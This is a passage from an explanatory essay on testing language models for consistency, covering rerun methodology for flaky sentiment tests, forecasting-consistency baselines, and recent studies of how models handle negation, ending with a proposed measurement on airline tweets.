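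Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern. The 10 percent figure makes me less sure, but it covers all four tasks, and sentiment analysis may do better. The task about relations between things had the highest failure rate of the four and allows several right answers. It makes up about a fifth of the no-change tests, compared with about a tenth of most other kinds of test.

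Their conclusion relies on running each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Counting the first run, 62 percent failed at least six times out of ten, and 28 percent failed every time, so many of the failures are repeatable. But they didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another try. Throwing out every failure that later passes, without also rerunning the passes, makes the reported failure rate too low.

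Repeating a test also doesn't separate real failures from false alarms. Among the violations the researchers examined, 21 percent of the real failures occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This makes sense because the bad edit is the same in every run.

In their forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues reworded each of 104 questions three times and recorded the largest gap between any two of the model's probabilities. Gaps above 0.2, which they counted as strong violations, occurred on 30.8 percent of questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and on far fewer for GPT-4. As a baseline, they sent the same question four times without rewording it. The number of calls matters because four answers make six pairs, and the largest of six gaps will usually be bigger than the gap between two answers.

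They attribute less than a fifth of the strong violations to randomness. That share probably wouldn't hold for a sentiment test with a tolerance of 0.1, because small random movements cross a lower threshold more often. But their models also reasoned in writing before forecasting, which leaves more room for variation than a prompt that asks for a single number.

Subtracting the baseline from the failure rate can overcorrect. In the example above, suppose that an added complaint lowers the score by 0.1 on average. Random variation would then have to raise the score by more than 0.2 to cause a violation, which happens in only about 0.2 percent of pairs instead of 8 percent. The baseline is therefore the most that randomness is likely to explain if the model handles the complaint correctly. A better remedy is to reduce the variation by averaging several calls for each text. Averaging five would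 cut the baseline from 8 percent to about 0.1 percent. Fluri and colleagues similarly took the median of several forecasts.

### Newer models and negation

The models that Cho and colleagues tested are now old. Racharak (2025) also applied software-style tests to language models doing sentiment analysis and reported various language errors, but that work predates the models of 2026. The closest newer evidence concerns negation in questions about facts, logic and pictures, not in sentiment analysis.

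In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They negated the questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and looked only at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. Any other city would have been a suitable answer to the second question, but the models repeated their first answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 percent.

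The more confident the models were in their original answer, the more often they repeated it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models handle negation. In the open models whose internal workings they could examine, negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a default alternative, such as Paris. These models still gave the original answer if its support was strong enough.

The 37 to 71 percent can't be used to estimate how often a model misreads negated praise, because these questions are unusual. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error. "Not good", by contrast, is common in reviews, and models have been trained on many examples of it.

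Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used word probabilities, which allowed them to separate the direction of a change from the final answer. They wrote 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair they compared two possible endings, in this case "frog" and "mammal". A model counted as sensitive to negation if

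$$\ln\frac{P(\text{mammal} \mid \text{with "not"})}{P(\text{frog} \mid \text{with "not"})} > \ln\frac{P(\text{mammal} \mid \text{without "not"})}{P(\text{frog} \mid \text{without "not"})}$$

This is a strong directional rule with a tolerance of zero. It requires only that adding "not" make "mammal" more likely relative to "frog". Six open models satisfied it in 95 to 98 percent of cases. Yet they preferred the right ending to the negated sentence in only 45 to 58 percent of cases, where chance would give 50, compared with 92 to 97 percent without the negation.

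If adding "not" to a sentence takes "frog" from 50 times as likely as "mammal" to only twice as likely, the model's prediction has moved in the right direction, but its answer is still wrong. Similarly, a classifier can lower a review's score without changing its label.

Zhou and colleagues found that some later parts of the networks made the wrong ending more likely again, apparently because "amphibian" and "frog" so often occur together. When they stopped those parts from using most of the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent for Mistral. They tried many cutoff points and reported the best result, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. The two models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

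None of these studies measures how often a model released in 2026 raises its score when somebody adds a complaint. That rate is unknown and can't be inferred from GPT-4's results. Someone could measure it with little work by adding each of ten insults to each of the 500 airline tweets from CheckList, then asking a current model to score every text, including the original tweets, five times. That would take 27,500 short calls.
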